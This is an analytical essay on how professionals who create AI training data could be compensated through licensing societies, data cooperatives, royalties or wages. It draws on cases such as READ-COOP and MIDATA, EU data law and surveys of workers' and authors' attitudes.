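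A licensing society can also use its power against other people. Its staff are paid from the fees it charges, so they may prefer a licence that brings in money now, even if many members would rather refuse. They may also be tempted to license too much, so that developers pay for permission they don't need. *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) asks whether Nordic societies comply with EU law when they extend their licences to AI uses that copyright exceptions already permit.

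Members can limit this by voting on each licence and publishing the society's costs, but non-members have no vote. A guild of experienced US lawyers could negotiate a high royalty for a system that mostly replaces junior lawyers, paralegals and lawyers abroad. It could also insist that developers buy only from its members, which would raise members' income by shutting out equally able competitors.

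Higher prices are also harder on small developers. OpenAI could easily pay a flat fee of $1 million, while a ten-person company building a tool for rural clinics might have to abandon the project. A fee set as a percentage of revenue is easier on a company that has yet to earn much. Legal work and reporting would still cost a small developer proportionately more, although a single licence should cost it less than hundreds of separate negotiations.

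*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) argues that requiring a licence for every piece of content would create major barriers to AI, and that countries with strict rules risk losing models that understand their own languages and cultures. Biga prefers the EU's system, in which developers can use works unless the owner has opted out, and thinks copyright can still protect creators when a model's output copies their work. Meta funded the research. The argument is strongest for the billions of web pages whose owners are hard to find. It is much weaker for rubrics, because developers already find, contract and pay the people who write them.

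### Effects on the data

No one knows yet whether a collective licence would persuade more experts to contribute. A surgeon who ignores a recruiter's message might listen to a surgical society that has checked the contract and can enforce it. British authors have said they support such licences, which suggests the same, but they were asked about work they had already written. A professional body can also reduce participation on purpose, because its bargaining power depends on its members being willing to refuse to contribute.

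A common price per rubric gives members as little incentive to make an effort as an equal royalty does. The professional body could add a quality bonus or expel careless members, and it might judge their work better than a data firm does. A society of kidney specialists, for example, knows who its best diagnosticians are, so it could have them review rubrics and put its own reputation behind the result.

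Vincent and colleagues argue that people provide better data when they have a stake in the gains. This is plausible, but they don't test it. Review by a professional society could make the data more uniform, because a panel that has to agree on one answer may remove unusual diagnoses along with mistakes. A society could avoid this by recording disagreements alongside the agreed answer and paying members for well-supported dissent.

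Members have more reason to accept a deal as fair if they elected the negotiators and voted on the terms. But few members may actually vote, as SAG-AFTRA's low turnout shows. The hardest people to satisfy would be junior colleagues who lose work to the system but were never eligible to join.

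## Data cooperatives

A data cooperative holds its contributors' data files, or the rights to them, so a developer has to deal with an organisation that the contributors own. When a guild bargains over expert data, the files usually stay with the employer or data firm that commissioned them.

The members of a data cooperative own it jointly and normally have one vote each, however much they have contributed. They vote on its board and on who may use the data. A radiologists' union, by contrast, can call a strike but has no archive of scans to license. In a data trust, trustees hold the data or the rights and have a legal duty to the people it came from, who may have no vote. Karya, a non-profit, gives its workers all the revenue from resales, but they don't own it, so they couldn't vote on a change to that rule.

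### From deposit to payment

Suppose 500 freelance tax lawyers each pay $250 to join a cooperative and deposit ten rubrics. They can transfer their rights to the cooperative or, more cautiously, keep them and authorise it to license the rubrics for a fixed period. Both options require the lawyers to own the rights. Claru's contributors have signed theirs away, and most employed lawyers' work belongs to their firms.

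A second lawyer then checks each rubric for mistakes and confidential client material, and the cooperative records who wrote it. That record helps with sales because, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out, buyers can't tell from inspecting data whether the seller has the necessary rights and consents. A cooperative with a signed permission from every member can guarantee that it has both.

Next, the members vote on who can buy their data and how it can be used. They might refuse exclusive deals or the use of their data in products sold directly to their own clients. A vote on every sale would be slow, so they would probably set general rules and elect a board to apply them.

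The cooperative gives buyers access, deducts its costs, and pays out or reinvests what is left. Suppose each developer pays $4 million for a two-year licence, and checking, staff and legal advice cost $3 million in total.

| Developers that buy | Licence income | Left after costs | Payment per rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 million | $1 million | $200 |
| 2 | $8 million | $5 million | $1,000 |
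| 3 | $12 million | $9 million | $1,800 |
| 4 | $16 million | $13 million | $2,600 |

Mercor pays its intellectual-property lawyers about $2,000 per task without making them wait for buyers, so this cooperative needs a fourth customer to do better. Renewals could also put it ahead. If the rubrics lose 15% of their value each year, a developer might renew after two years for about $2.9 million, and the cooperative would spend little on further checking.

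### A cooperative that reads old handwriting

READ-COOP, based in Innsbruck, runs Transkribus, an AI platform that turns images of historical documents into text. Universities and their partners developed Transkribus with €10.6 million in EU research grants, and founded the cooperative in 2019 when the grants ended. Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025) give the fullest history in *The artificial intelligence cooperative*. Most of them sat on READ-COOP's board, and one of the paper's two peer reviewers did not approve it.

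An individual member of READ-COOP buys a €250 share and pays €62.50 a year for one vote. An institution gets one vote for every four shares, up to a maximum of five votes. In October 2024 the cooperative had 227 members, and only four had ever cancelled. Private individuals made up 45% of the members but held only 10% of the shares. By February 2026 it had 271 members in 37 countries, according to InovaCoop, a Brazilian site about innovation in cooperatives.

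READ-COOP doesn't distribute profits, and its members receive services instead of money. Member benefits listed in its *Join us, become part of the revolution of handwritten text recognition* include a 10% discount, some free credits for processing documents, and early access to new features. Membership fees don't cover READ-COOP's costs, so it also sells credits to users and takes on large transcription contracts. In early 2024, after growing quickly, it cut its workforce slightly, reducing staff costs from 85% to 70% of turnover.

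Members help run the cooperative. Attendance at its annual meeting, including by proxy, rose from 34 members in 2020 to 75 in 2025, but fell from 62% of the membership to 29% as membership grew faster. That is still high for a cooperative. Terras and colleagues cite earlier research in which at most 5% of members took part in governance.

READ-COOP's members have also contributed skilled work. One of its models, Dutch Demeter, was trained on 18 million words of transcriptions from members such as Amsterdam's city archive and the Dutch National Archives. But archives need their pages transcribed and don't sell transcription, so they benefit when software can do it. A tax lawyer who joins a data cooperative, however, may be training a competitor. READ-COOP's growth is therefore weak evidence that experts who fear replacement would join one.

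### Patients and drivers

MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative, lets people store their health records and other personal data on an encrypted platform. According to MIDATA's *My Data*, members decide case by case whether to share data with researchers, and they elect an ethics board that reviews requests. Individual consent gives each member more control than a majority vote would, but a buyer can't know in advance how much data it will get.

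MIDATA deliberately doesn't pay people for their data. Its co-founder Ernst Hafen told Nesta that financial incentives for sharing were "exactly the wrong incentives". When a third party pays to use members' data, the money funds the cooperative's non-profit work, according to the statement of purpose in Onlineinfo.ch's *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, an unofficial copy of Swiss company records. The page listed the cooperative as active in June 2026, more than ten years after it began. None of these accounts gives its revenue or number of members, so its survival doesn't show that selling data covers its costs.

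*SALUSCOOP* (Guanyabens, 2020) describes Salus Coop, a non-profit in Barcelona that helps citizens manage their health data and makes more of it available to researchers. It is unclear how many people joined or whether the cooperative still operates. *A Review of Medical Data Sharing Initiatives* concludes that health data cooperatives still need viable business models.

Driver's Seat came closer to selling the records of people's work. It launched in the United States in 2019 as a cooperative for ride-hailing and delivery drivers. Its free app collected data on their hours and earnings and showed them which trips paid best. According to DRK Foundation, one of its backers, the cooperative sold combined data to local and state governments for planning and policy. The Rockefeller Foundation also supported it.

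By March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory was describing Driver's Seat in the past tense and listing its challenges as finding funding and competing for market share. By September 2024 it had come under the Worker's Algorithm Observatory, according to *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability* (2024). The cooperative seems to have stopped trading independently after about five years, despite support from two foundations, though neither source records a formal closure. Drivers and researchers can still use its tool to investigate how the platforms treat workers.

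Pooled data can be useful to workers even if nobody buys it. The tool FairFare collects ride-hailing drivers' records to show how much commission the platforms take. A union in Colorado wanted such figures to support a bill in the state legislature. Lawyers could pool records of what data firms paid them and how often the firms rejected their work, and use them in negotiations.

None of these cooperatives pays doctors, lawyers or programmers a cash share of AI income. Data unions have begun experimenting with collective bargaining over training data, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas still described these efforts as "nascent" in August 2026.

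### Money before the first sale

At Mercor's rate, the 500 lawyers in the example would do $10 million worth of work before their cooperative sold anything. Their joining fees come to $125,000, which would pay for only 62 of the 5,000 rubrics when they were delivered, so only lawyers who could afford to wait for their money would accept the arrangement.

Outside investors have little reason to fill the gap. The original proposal for READ-COOP listed the rule that members could sell their shares only at face value as an advantage, because it prevented speculation. But under that rule, an investor who puts in €1 million can't sell the stake for more than that, however successful the cooperative becomes. A limit on votes also protects members by preventing large investors from taking control, but it makes the investment less attractive.

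The Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing company in New York, had raised about $300,000, mostly as debt, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). Mercor raised 2,500 times as much in its November 2026 round alone.

Terras and colleagues cite a more encouraging figure, that 80.4% of new cooperatives survive their first five years, compared with 44.1% of companies in general. But this covers cooperatives of all kinds and leaves out projects that never found enough money to start. READ-COOP had its platform, its first users and several large contracts before it became a cooperative. A lawyers' cooperative might need a grant, a loan from a professional body, or a developer willing to pay in advance. It could also start with work that members have already written and own, which would cost much less.

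### Outsiders and dissatisfied specialists

A developer that dislikes the cooperative's price can go to a data firm. If contractors receive 70 cents of each dollar that customers spend, paying them $2,000 for each of 5,000 new rubrics would cost the developer about $14 million, and it would own the rubrics permanently. The cooperative's licence is cheaper, at $4 million, because several buyers share the cost, but this advantage disappears if the buyer insists on exclusive data.

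The best customers may therefore be companies that can't afford $14 million. Vincent and colleagues advise small AI companies to build relationships with trusted data intermediaries that can supply what they need. The cooperative would still have to find four such companies that could pay $4 million each, or many more at a lower price.

A cooperative of tax lawyers can't stop thousands of other tax lawyers from selling similar rubrics. In Cullen and colleagues' model, workers do best under collective ownership, but the model assumes that the employer has no data if talks with the group fail. A cooperative that tried to create that situation by keeping outsiders from selling would risk breaking competition law.

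Skilled members can also become competitors. Suppose 50 of the 500 lawyers are specialists whose rubrics account for 40% of what buyers will pay. If everyone gets an equal share, these 50 receive 10% of the money. They could leave, sell their rubrics at half price, and still double their income before costs. The remaining members would then have a less valuable collection and the same staff to pay.

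Paying members in proportion to the data they supply might not prevent a cooperative from splitting. The World Economic Forum's *The key to designing sustainable data cooperatives* (2022) describes a study of payment rules that found proportional payment sometimes fails, partly because some members are more reluctant to share than others. It recommends "Robin-Hood-style adjustments" and warns that a poor rule can lead members to withhold data or break away in smaller groups.

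A practical compromise for the tax lawyers might be a fixed fee for every accepted rubric, a higher fee in subjects that buyers find scarce, and an equal share of any surplus. The members would have to agree on which subjects count as scarce, though most would not specialize in them. With one vote each, the 450 other members could always outvote the 50 specialists, so the specialists might want their higher rate written into the cooperative's rules before they joined.

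### Keeping control after a sale

Once a developer has copied the rubrics, the cooperative can't physically take them back. A licence that expires after two years can forbid further training, and a contract can require the developer to delete its copies. But neither undoes the training of existing models, and the cooperative would need an auditor to find out whether the developer had stopped using the rubrics.

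A cooperative can avoid some of this by keeping the data on its own computers. In 2017 *Ethical sharing of health data in online platforms* described how MIDATA encrypted each person's records separately, so that even its managers couldn't read them without permission. Similarly, in October 2024 users could run 230 shared models on READ-COOP's platform but could not download them. Terras and colleagues fear that large AI companies would otherwise absorb the models and offer competing tools.

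Some READ-COOP members dislike the restriction on models. In a 2023 survey, one complained about not owning the model data, and another said access within Transkribus was "not really shared access". Users can export their own transcriptions, but the restriction still fits poorly with the open exchange that many researchers expect. The survey had only 34 respondents, many of them early members, so it can't show how common these complaints are.

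The tax lawyers could offer rubrics as a scoring service. A developer would send its model's answers to the cooperative, which would return the scores and keep the criteria secret. The cooperative could then charge for each batch and cut off a customer that didn't pay. But developers may refuse to send unreleased models' answers to an outside organisation. A developer that did send them could compare thousands of scores and work out many of the criteria. The model would also keep learning from the scores, which is why developers would buy them.

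New material is a more dependable reason to renew. The cooperative could sell a subscription that includes revisions whenever tax rules change, so even a developer that had copied every old rubric might keep paying. But members would have to keep working to earn that money.

### The EU's rules for data cooperatives

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, has a provision for data cooperatives. Their members must be individuals whom the data concerns, one-person businesses, or small and medium-sized companies. Their main aims include helping members make informed choices about data and negotiating terms on their behalf. Freelance tax lawyers could set up such a cooperative, but large law firms could not.

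An organisation that offers these services in the EU has to notify a national authority. It may pass members' data to users but may not use the data for its own purposes, and it has to provide the service through a separate legal entity. If the lawyers also wanted to build their own AI tax adviser, they would probably need a second company.

The Act excludes services that focus on copyright-protected content. Since copyright may cover the wording of rubrics and model answers, a cooperative that mainly licenses these could fall outside the Act. Recordings of how lawyers use their software would fit the Act better.

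The Act regulates a service and doesn't create a new kind of company. The lawyers could use national cooperative law or, like READ-COOP, form a European Cooperative Society, which needs at least five founders, links to more than one EU country, and €30,000 in capital.

Terras and colleagues cite critics who called the draft Act a "missed opportunity" because it said so little about cooperatives. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed merging the Act into another law, the Data Act, and making registration voluntary for data intermediaries. That would reduce paperwork for small cooperatives, but neither version requires developers to buy from them.

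### Joining, effort and quality

Some people contribute data to cooperatives such as READ-COOP and MIDATA without being paid cash. They may do so partly because they want control over their data. A cooperative can let members correct, restrict or withdraw their contributions, at least until a buyer has trained on them. Many professionals in the experiment by Song and colleagues wanted this kind of control. But nobody has offered surgeons or senior lawyers a choice between a cooperative and an ordinary data firm, so it is unknown which of them would join a cooperative.

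There is no direct evidence that members of a data cooperative work more carefully than contractors. If members split the income equally, they would have as little incentive to take care as they do under an equal royalty. Pride in a shared library might make up for this, as might knowing that colleagues will review their work.

A cooperative's members review each other's work and elect the board that judges it, so a board that rejects a fifth of the rubrics may lose the next election. A data firm doesn't have this weakness. To reduce it, the cooperative could hide authors' names from reviewers, have outsiders check a sample, and write the standards into its contracts with buyers, so that members can't relax them without losing sales.

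There is also no good evidence that cooperative ownership improves the data. Transkribus could provide some, because anyone can count the characters it gets wrong. By the end of the grants in 2019, it could read handwriting with an error rate below 5%, and the average for handwriting is now about 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first describes what the system could achieve and the second covers a much larger range of models and documents. Even a clear improvement would not show that members had supplied better transcriptions, because READ-COOP also changed its recognition software several times.

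Voting gives a cooperative's members a fairer say than a data firm's contractors have, but voting members may be a small fraction of contributors. READ-COOP improves its models with transcriptions from users as well as members, and Terras and colleagues say it does so openly and with consent. By February 2026 it had more than 500,000 registered users, or about 1,800 for every voting member. Many of these users may barely use Transkribus, and those who want a vote can buy a share.

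## Which arrangements would be seen as legitimate

A fair procedure can still lead to an unfair division of the gains. A procedure is fair if the people affected hear about the arrangement in time, can refuse it, have a say in its terms and can leave it later. Whether the division is fair depends on who gets how much, and for what. For example, a cooperative's members can vote on a sale, but the majority might approve a split that the minority thinks is unfair.

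People can object to the procedure behind an arrangement and accept the price, and vice versa. Meta's petitioners mostly complained about procedure, while a lawyer who has read and signed Claru's contract may object only to the price. The pathologists in the Paige.AI dispute complained about both.

### What employees would like to control

In their 2025 survey, Cullen and colleagues asked the 504 participants who had watched the video about AI training whether they would like or dislike each of three policies at their own workplace. They didn't ask the other participants because the policy descriptions would have given away the video's main point.

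The first policy would require employers to get a worker's permission before training AI on that worker's data, and would let them pay an agreed price for it. The second would have everyone in the same role decide jointly and divide the money. The third would bar employers from training AI on records of everyday work or selling the records for that purpose.

Individual control was the most popular policy. But people could favour more than one, so some of its supporters may have been equally happy with a group sale.

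The ban would still allow developers to hire people specifically to produce training data, as Mercor does. Some supporters of the ban may dislike having their ordinary work recorded but not object to paid training projects.

Individual control came with both a veto and a payment, so its popularity doesn't show whether people wanted the veto or the payment. The description also left out the main problem with selling alone, which is that colleagues' sales could push the price down. The March 2026 draft reports the same preference for individual ownership, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute.

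Participants would accept an average pay cut of 2.1% for individual control, 1.1% for joint control and 0.5% for the ban, or about $1,850, $930 and $390 a year on the sample's average salary. These averages are small because most participants wouldn't take any pay cut for these rights.

Many employees also think their employer already has a right to the data. Cullen and colleagues asked workers whether they agreed with a statement that began "My employer pays me for my work" and concluded that the employer should therefore have the rights to recordings of how the worker does it. In the control group, 50% agreed and 14% disagreed. Among those who had watched a video about how AI training works, 47% agreed and 22% disagreed. The video roughly doubled strong disagreement, from 6% to 11%.

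### What writers say about consent, credit and pay

Writers seem much more hostile to AI training. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors at the end of 2024. 91% said it was unfair to train generative AI on writers' and illustrators' work "without compensation". But 79% would not allow training on their existing works even for compensation, and 77% said the same about future works.

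That leaves about 88 people who would allow it, of whom roughly three-quarters wanted money. Half of those would accept less than $1,000 per work, so the $2,500 that HarperCollins paid its authors would have been enough for them. But people willing to sell were only about one in six of the whole sample. If the others meant what they said, a higher price would attract few of them.

Some respondents may not have meant their answers, because nobody had offered them any money. The Society also helped run the survey, and members chose whether to answer, so people with strong feelings are probably overrepresented. Still, Liang and colleagues point out that the objection was no weaker for older works, as it should have been if it were purely commercial.

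In the much larger ALCS survey, 91% of British authors were open to AI training if they had given permission, according to Publishers Weekly. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the difference may come from the questions asked. A novelist who would always refuse can still agree that developers should ask first, so the 91% may include many people who would never give permission.

Another British survey suggests that writers want to decide individually whether AI developers can use their work, and want a collective body to negotiate the licences. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports the views of 258 published novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 publishing professionals. Of the whole group, 86% preferred a system in which developers must get permission before using a work and then pay for it. When asked who should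 handle licensing, 48% of the novelists chose a union, society or other industry body, the most popular answer.

The employees in Cullen's study were less keen on acting together than the novelists, perhaps because under their version of joint control a worker who wanted to refuse could be outvoted. Novelists also have societies that collect money for them, while only about a third of the employees belonged to a union.

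93% of these novelists would probably or definitely opt out of AI training if the law allowed it by default. They weren't opposed to AI in general. A third used it in their work, mostly for tasks such as looking things up, and 80% of all respondents thought it benefited parts of society.

*Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers, found that they unanimously opposed training AI on copyrighted creative work without consent and compensation. Most would refuse consent even if offered payment, because they had professional and ethical objections.

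Credit is a separate demand from payment. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) held hour-long interviews with 20 creative workers, who were artists and designers, writers, or programmers. They conclude that protecting creative workers through consent, credit and compensation is less straightforward than the popular slogan suggests. They also cite earlier research in which creative workers accepted less pay in return for having their names on their work. Contributors give up any credit as author under Claru's contract, so a higher fee would not meet the demand for credit.

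It is too late for creators to refuse consent for work that developers have already used. In a survey by the New Zealand Society of Authors with 120 complete responses from writers and publishers, 73% of those who knew of such use had not consented to it. The Australian Society of Authors (2025) wants developers to pay Australian creators for as long as their works remain in the models. These payments would be a royalty in place of the permission that developers did not seek. The rule would be hard to apply because courts in Britain and Germany have disagreed about whether a model contains the works that trained it.

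There is less evidence on paid experts. Academics and professionals who train AI have described the work to interviewers as consulting, a service, a side job or exploitation. Some feared it would undermine their fields, and others saw a chance to influence the technology from the inside. Performers' views on AI are hard to infer from SAG-AFTRA's contract vote because turnout was low and the contract covered many other issues.

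### How data firms talk about expertise

Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol studied how companies that buy experts' work describe it in public. They collected posts on X by five data firms and their chief executives, and transcripts of 29 podcasts on which the executives appeared between June and December 2025. According to Rutgers, where Wolfe teaches, they grouped the executives' statements about the expertise of AI systems, people and institutions into three themes for each. The study won a best paper award at CHIWORK 2026, a conference on technology and work.

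Dangol thinks the firms' vision of expert work "looks precarious" and resembles what lower-paid workers already experience in the gig economy. She also objects that companies are investing tens of billions of dollars in this future with little public input. Wolfe worries about what happens to a society that promised people a comfortable life if they worked hard to learn a skill, and then made that skill cheap.

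Executives on podcasts usually want to impress customers, investors and recruits, so they may exaggerate how much they need experts and how soon AI will match them. The study is good evidence of what the firms promise in public, but it can't show how they treat contributors or whether contributors mind.

*Human Labor Behind AI*, a 2026 conference paper, looked at 223 Mercor job advertisements from one day in December 2025 and found average pay of $74 an hour. It describes the work as often well paid but insecure, with opaque rules, unequal access to tasks and regional differences in pay. A Mercor contractor could reasonably be satisfied with the rate and still think the procedure unfair.

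### Does a fair hourly wage settle the debt?

Suppose a developer pays a dermatologist $200 an hour, more than she earns at her clinic, to correct an AI system's diagnoses. On one view, the developer owes her nothing more. She knows what the work is for, could have refused, and keeps her fee even if the product fails. Similarly, an engineer who designs a machine that replaces factory workers usually gets a salary and no royalty, and a medical professor doesn't collect a percentage of former students' incomes. The professionals studied by Esposito and Zhang reported earning more per hour on micro1 than in their main jobs, which makes it hard to argue that all such contracts exploit people.

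The argument assumes that the wage already covers the use of the work to train AI. Ajunwa, in an essay for the Yale Law Journal Forum, uses the term "captured capital" for the coercive collection and use of workers' data to automate their work and eventually displace them. She argues that this practice calls for legal redress. An employee whose boss starts recording her in her tenth year on the job agreed to a salary for doing the work, and probably never considered what a recording of it was worth. She may also be unable to refuse without resigning.

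This objection is much weaker for the dermatologist, who took on the training as a separate job. It has some force for contractors like Katya, who needed the rent money and didn't know who the client was. But a higher fee or more information would address her complaint, so it doesn't necessarily justify giving her a share of the product.

A second objection is that competition keeps the fee far below what the data is worth. In the earlier example, three doctors who sold separately received a total of 15 for notes worth 100 to the developer. Defenders of the wage can reply that competition sets most prices, including the price of bread. But selling a loaf doesn't reduce a baker's future sales, whereas a doctor who helps to automate diagnosis may have fewer patients later, as may every other doctor. Even an hourly rate that is generous for the work itself can be too little to compensate for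 a shorter career.

An expert who foresees being replaced can ask for more, but will lose the work if someone else accepts the ordinary rate. Whether the resulting fee is unfair depends on whether people are entitled only to a price they freely accepted or also to a reasonable share of what they helped create, and better wage data can't settle that question.

A third objection concerns who owns the finished system. Tholen (2026) argues in *From Human Capital to Asset Ownership* that AI earns its owners money largely because they control access to it, while university-educated workers get less for their qualifications. If that is right, even a good wage leaves experts without the main source of future income.

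But this is an argument for wider ownership in general, and it gives the dermatologist no better claim than it gives a cleaner who has never trained an AI system. American Compass' *Don't Rage Against the Machines, Own Them* quotes the Harvard economist Richard Freeman, who called in 2015 for "all of us to have a substantial ownership stake" in the machines that compete for our jobs. A stake for everyone would avoid the problem of measuring contributions, but it would give people who had spent hundreds of hours training AI no more than people who had done none.

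The wage argument is strongest for a contractor who has good information and other sources of income, and weakest for an employee who never agreed to be recorded. In either case, the wage goes only to the person who did the training.

### People the contract leaves out

Colleagues who lose work to the system can claim payment for their loss but not for a contribution, because they made none. The usual objection is that nobody has a right to protection from competition. Taxi drivers, for example, got no compensation when navigation apps made their knowledge of the streets less valuable. But many societies help people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own, usually through severance pay and unemployment insurance, neither of which requires proof that the employer wronged anyone.

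Junior professionals may lose their route into the profession. In a survey described by WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market*, a majority of workers agreed that the routine tasks given to junior staff build the skills needed for more advanced work. If AI does the simple contract reviews, a law graduate has fewer chances to learn to do the difficult ones.

Paying contributors could widen the gap between generations. Share Alliance's *Stock for Data and Creativity* (2026), a set of campaign slides, argues that compensation should reach the age group that loses the jobs. The slides cite Stanford research in which employment among older groups stayed level or rose. Data firms look for experienced workers, so a royalty would mostly go to those already established.

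Juniors and AI developers share some interests. *The AI Skill Trap* models workers who gain skill by doing tasks themselves and can hand some of those tasks to AI. In the model, people use AI too much because they don't bear the consequences of the gradual decline in data quality that follows. A developer that wants experienced radiologists to write rubrics in 2045 needs hospitals to train beginners now, but each developer would prefer that someone else pay for the training.

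Teachers and earlier generations also helped to produce the expertise. A radiologist's method may come from a supervisor, who learned it from a textbook based on decades of other people's cases. Nobody could trace and pay all these people, but a contribution to medical schools or junior posts would at least support the institutions that passed the knowledge on. Kyi and colleagues trace the slogan "consent, credit, compensation" to a 2017 effort to protect Indigenous peoples' cultural property, which also involved shared knowledge.

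Patients' and clients' claim to privacy comes before anyone's claim to money. A doctor can sell her own judgement about kidney disease, but she can't include a patient's records, however large the royalty. Employers have a similar claim over confidential documents, such as those Mercor asked professionals to supply from earlier jobs. Employers have a much weaker claim to general skills, because workers normally take these with them when they leave.

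Consumers may gain from cheaper advice and faster diagnoses, so an arrangement that blocks a useful system can harm them too. A royalty could also raise the prices they pay, as it does in Luo and colleagues' model of an image platform. People who can't afford a lawyer might reasonably object if a lawyers' guild made the AI alternative expensive.

### The radiologist whose colleagues refused

These claims conflict when a well-paid expert helps to build a system that displaces people who did not want to be involved. Suppose a developer offers ten radiologists at a hospital $300 an hour to train an AI system. Nine refuse because they fear for their jobs. One accepts and earns $150,000 for 500 hours of work. Ten hospitals, including this one, then buy the system for $200,000 a year each, and each cuts four radiologist posts that paid $400,000 apiece. The 40 displaced radiologists, including four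 of the nine who refused, find other jobs that pay $80,000 a year less.

| Arrangement | Procedure | Division | What the refusers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly fee | Each person can refuse, but the firm writes the terms | Pay for hours worked, with no later share | Nothing |
| Equity | Small shareholders have little influence | Depends on the value of the whole company | Nothing |
| Royalty | The payer often sets the rate and can change it | Depends on sales and the allocation rule | Nothing |
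| Professional licence | Members can vote on the terms | One price for all, with the option of a hardship fund | Perhaps a hardship payment |
| Data cooperative | Members vote on buyers and uses | Members choose the rule | Nothing, unless members vote to help them |

The hourly fee respects individual consent, because the developer used nobody's work without permission. But the nine radiologists who refused could only withhold their own data, and had no say over a system that could replace them anyway.

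Equity or a royalty would make the contributor better off but do nothing for those who refused. A 5% royalty on the system's $2 million annual revenue would bring the contributor $100,000 a year. The colleagues who had lost their jobs might find this harder to accept than a one-time fee, since the contributor would earn more as more hospitals cut jobs.

A professional body could send the royalty to the displaced radiologists instead, but each would get only $2,500. Their combined loss is $3.2 million a year, which is more than the developer's entire revenue from the system. The hospitals save $16 million a year in salaries and pay $2 million for the software, so they could cover the whole loss and still keep more than $10 million. A royalty on the developer's revenue would not draw on those savings, but a hospital doctors' union could secure some of them for the radiologists by negotiating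 severance pay, retraining or a guarantee that posts will disappear only when people retire.

If the ten radiologists had been members of a cooperative or union that controlled the work, the nine could have voted the project down. That would have given them a real say in the decision, but it would also have meant overruling a colleague who wanted to do the work and perhaps believed it would help patients. The vote might also have achieved nothing, because the developer could have hired a radiologist in another city.

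A contributor can argue in defence that somebody else would have trained the system anyway. But every member of a group that together made the system possible could say the same. The argument is a better reason not to blame one radiologist than to leave displaced colleagues without help. Those colleagues have a stronger claim against the hospitals, which chose to cut the posts and keep the savings, than against the person who accepted $300 an hour to train the system.
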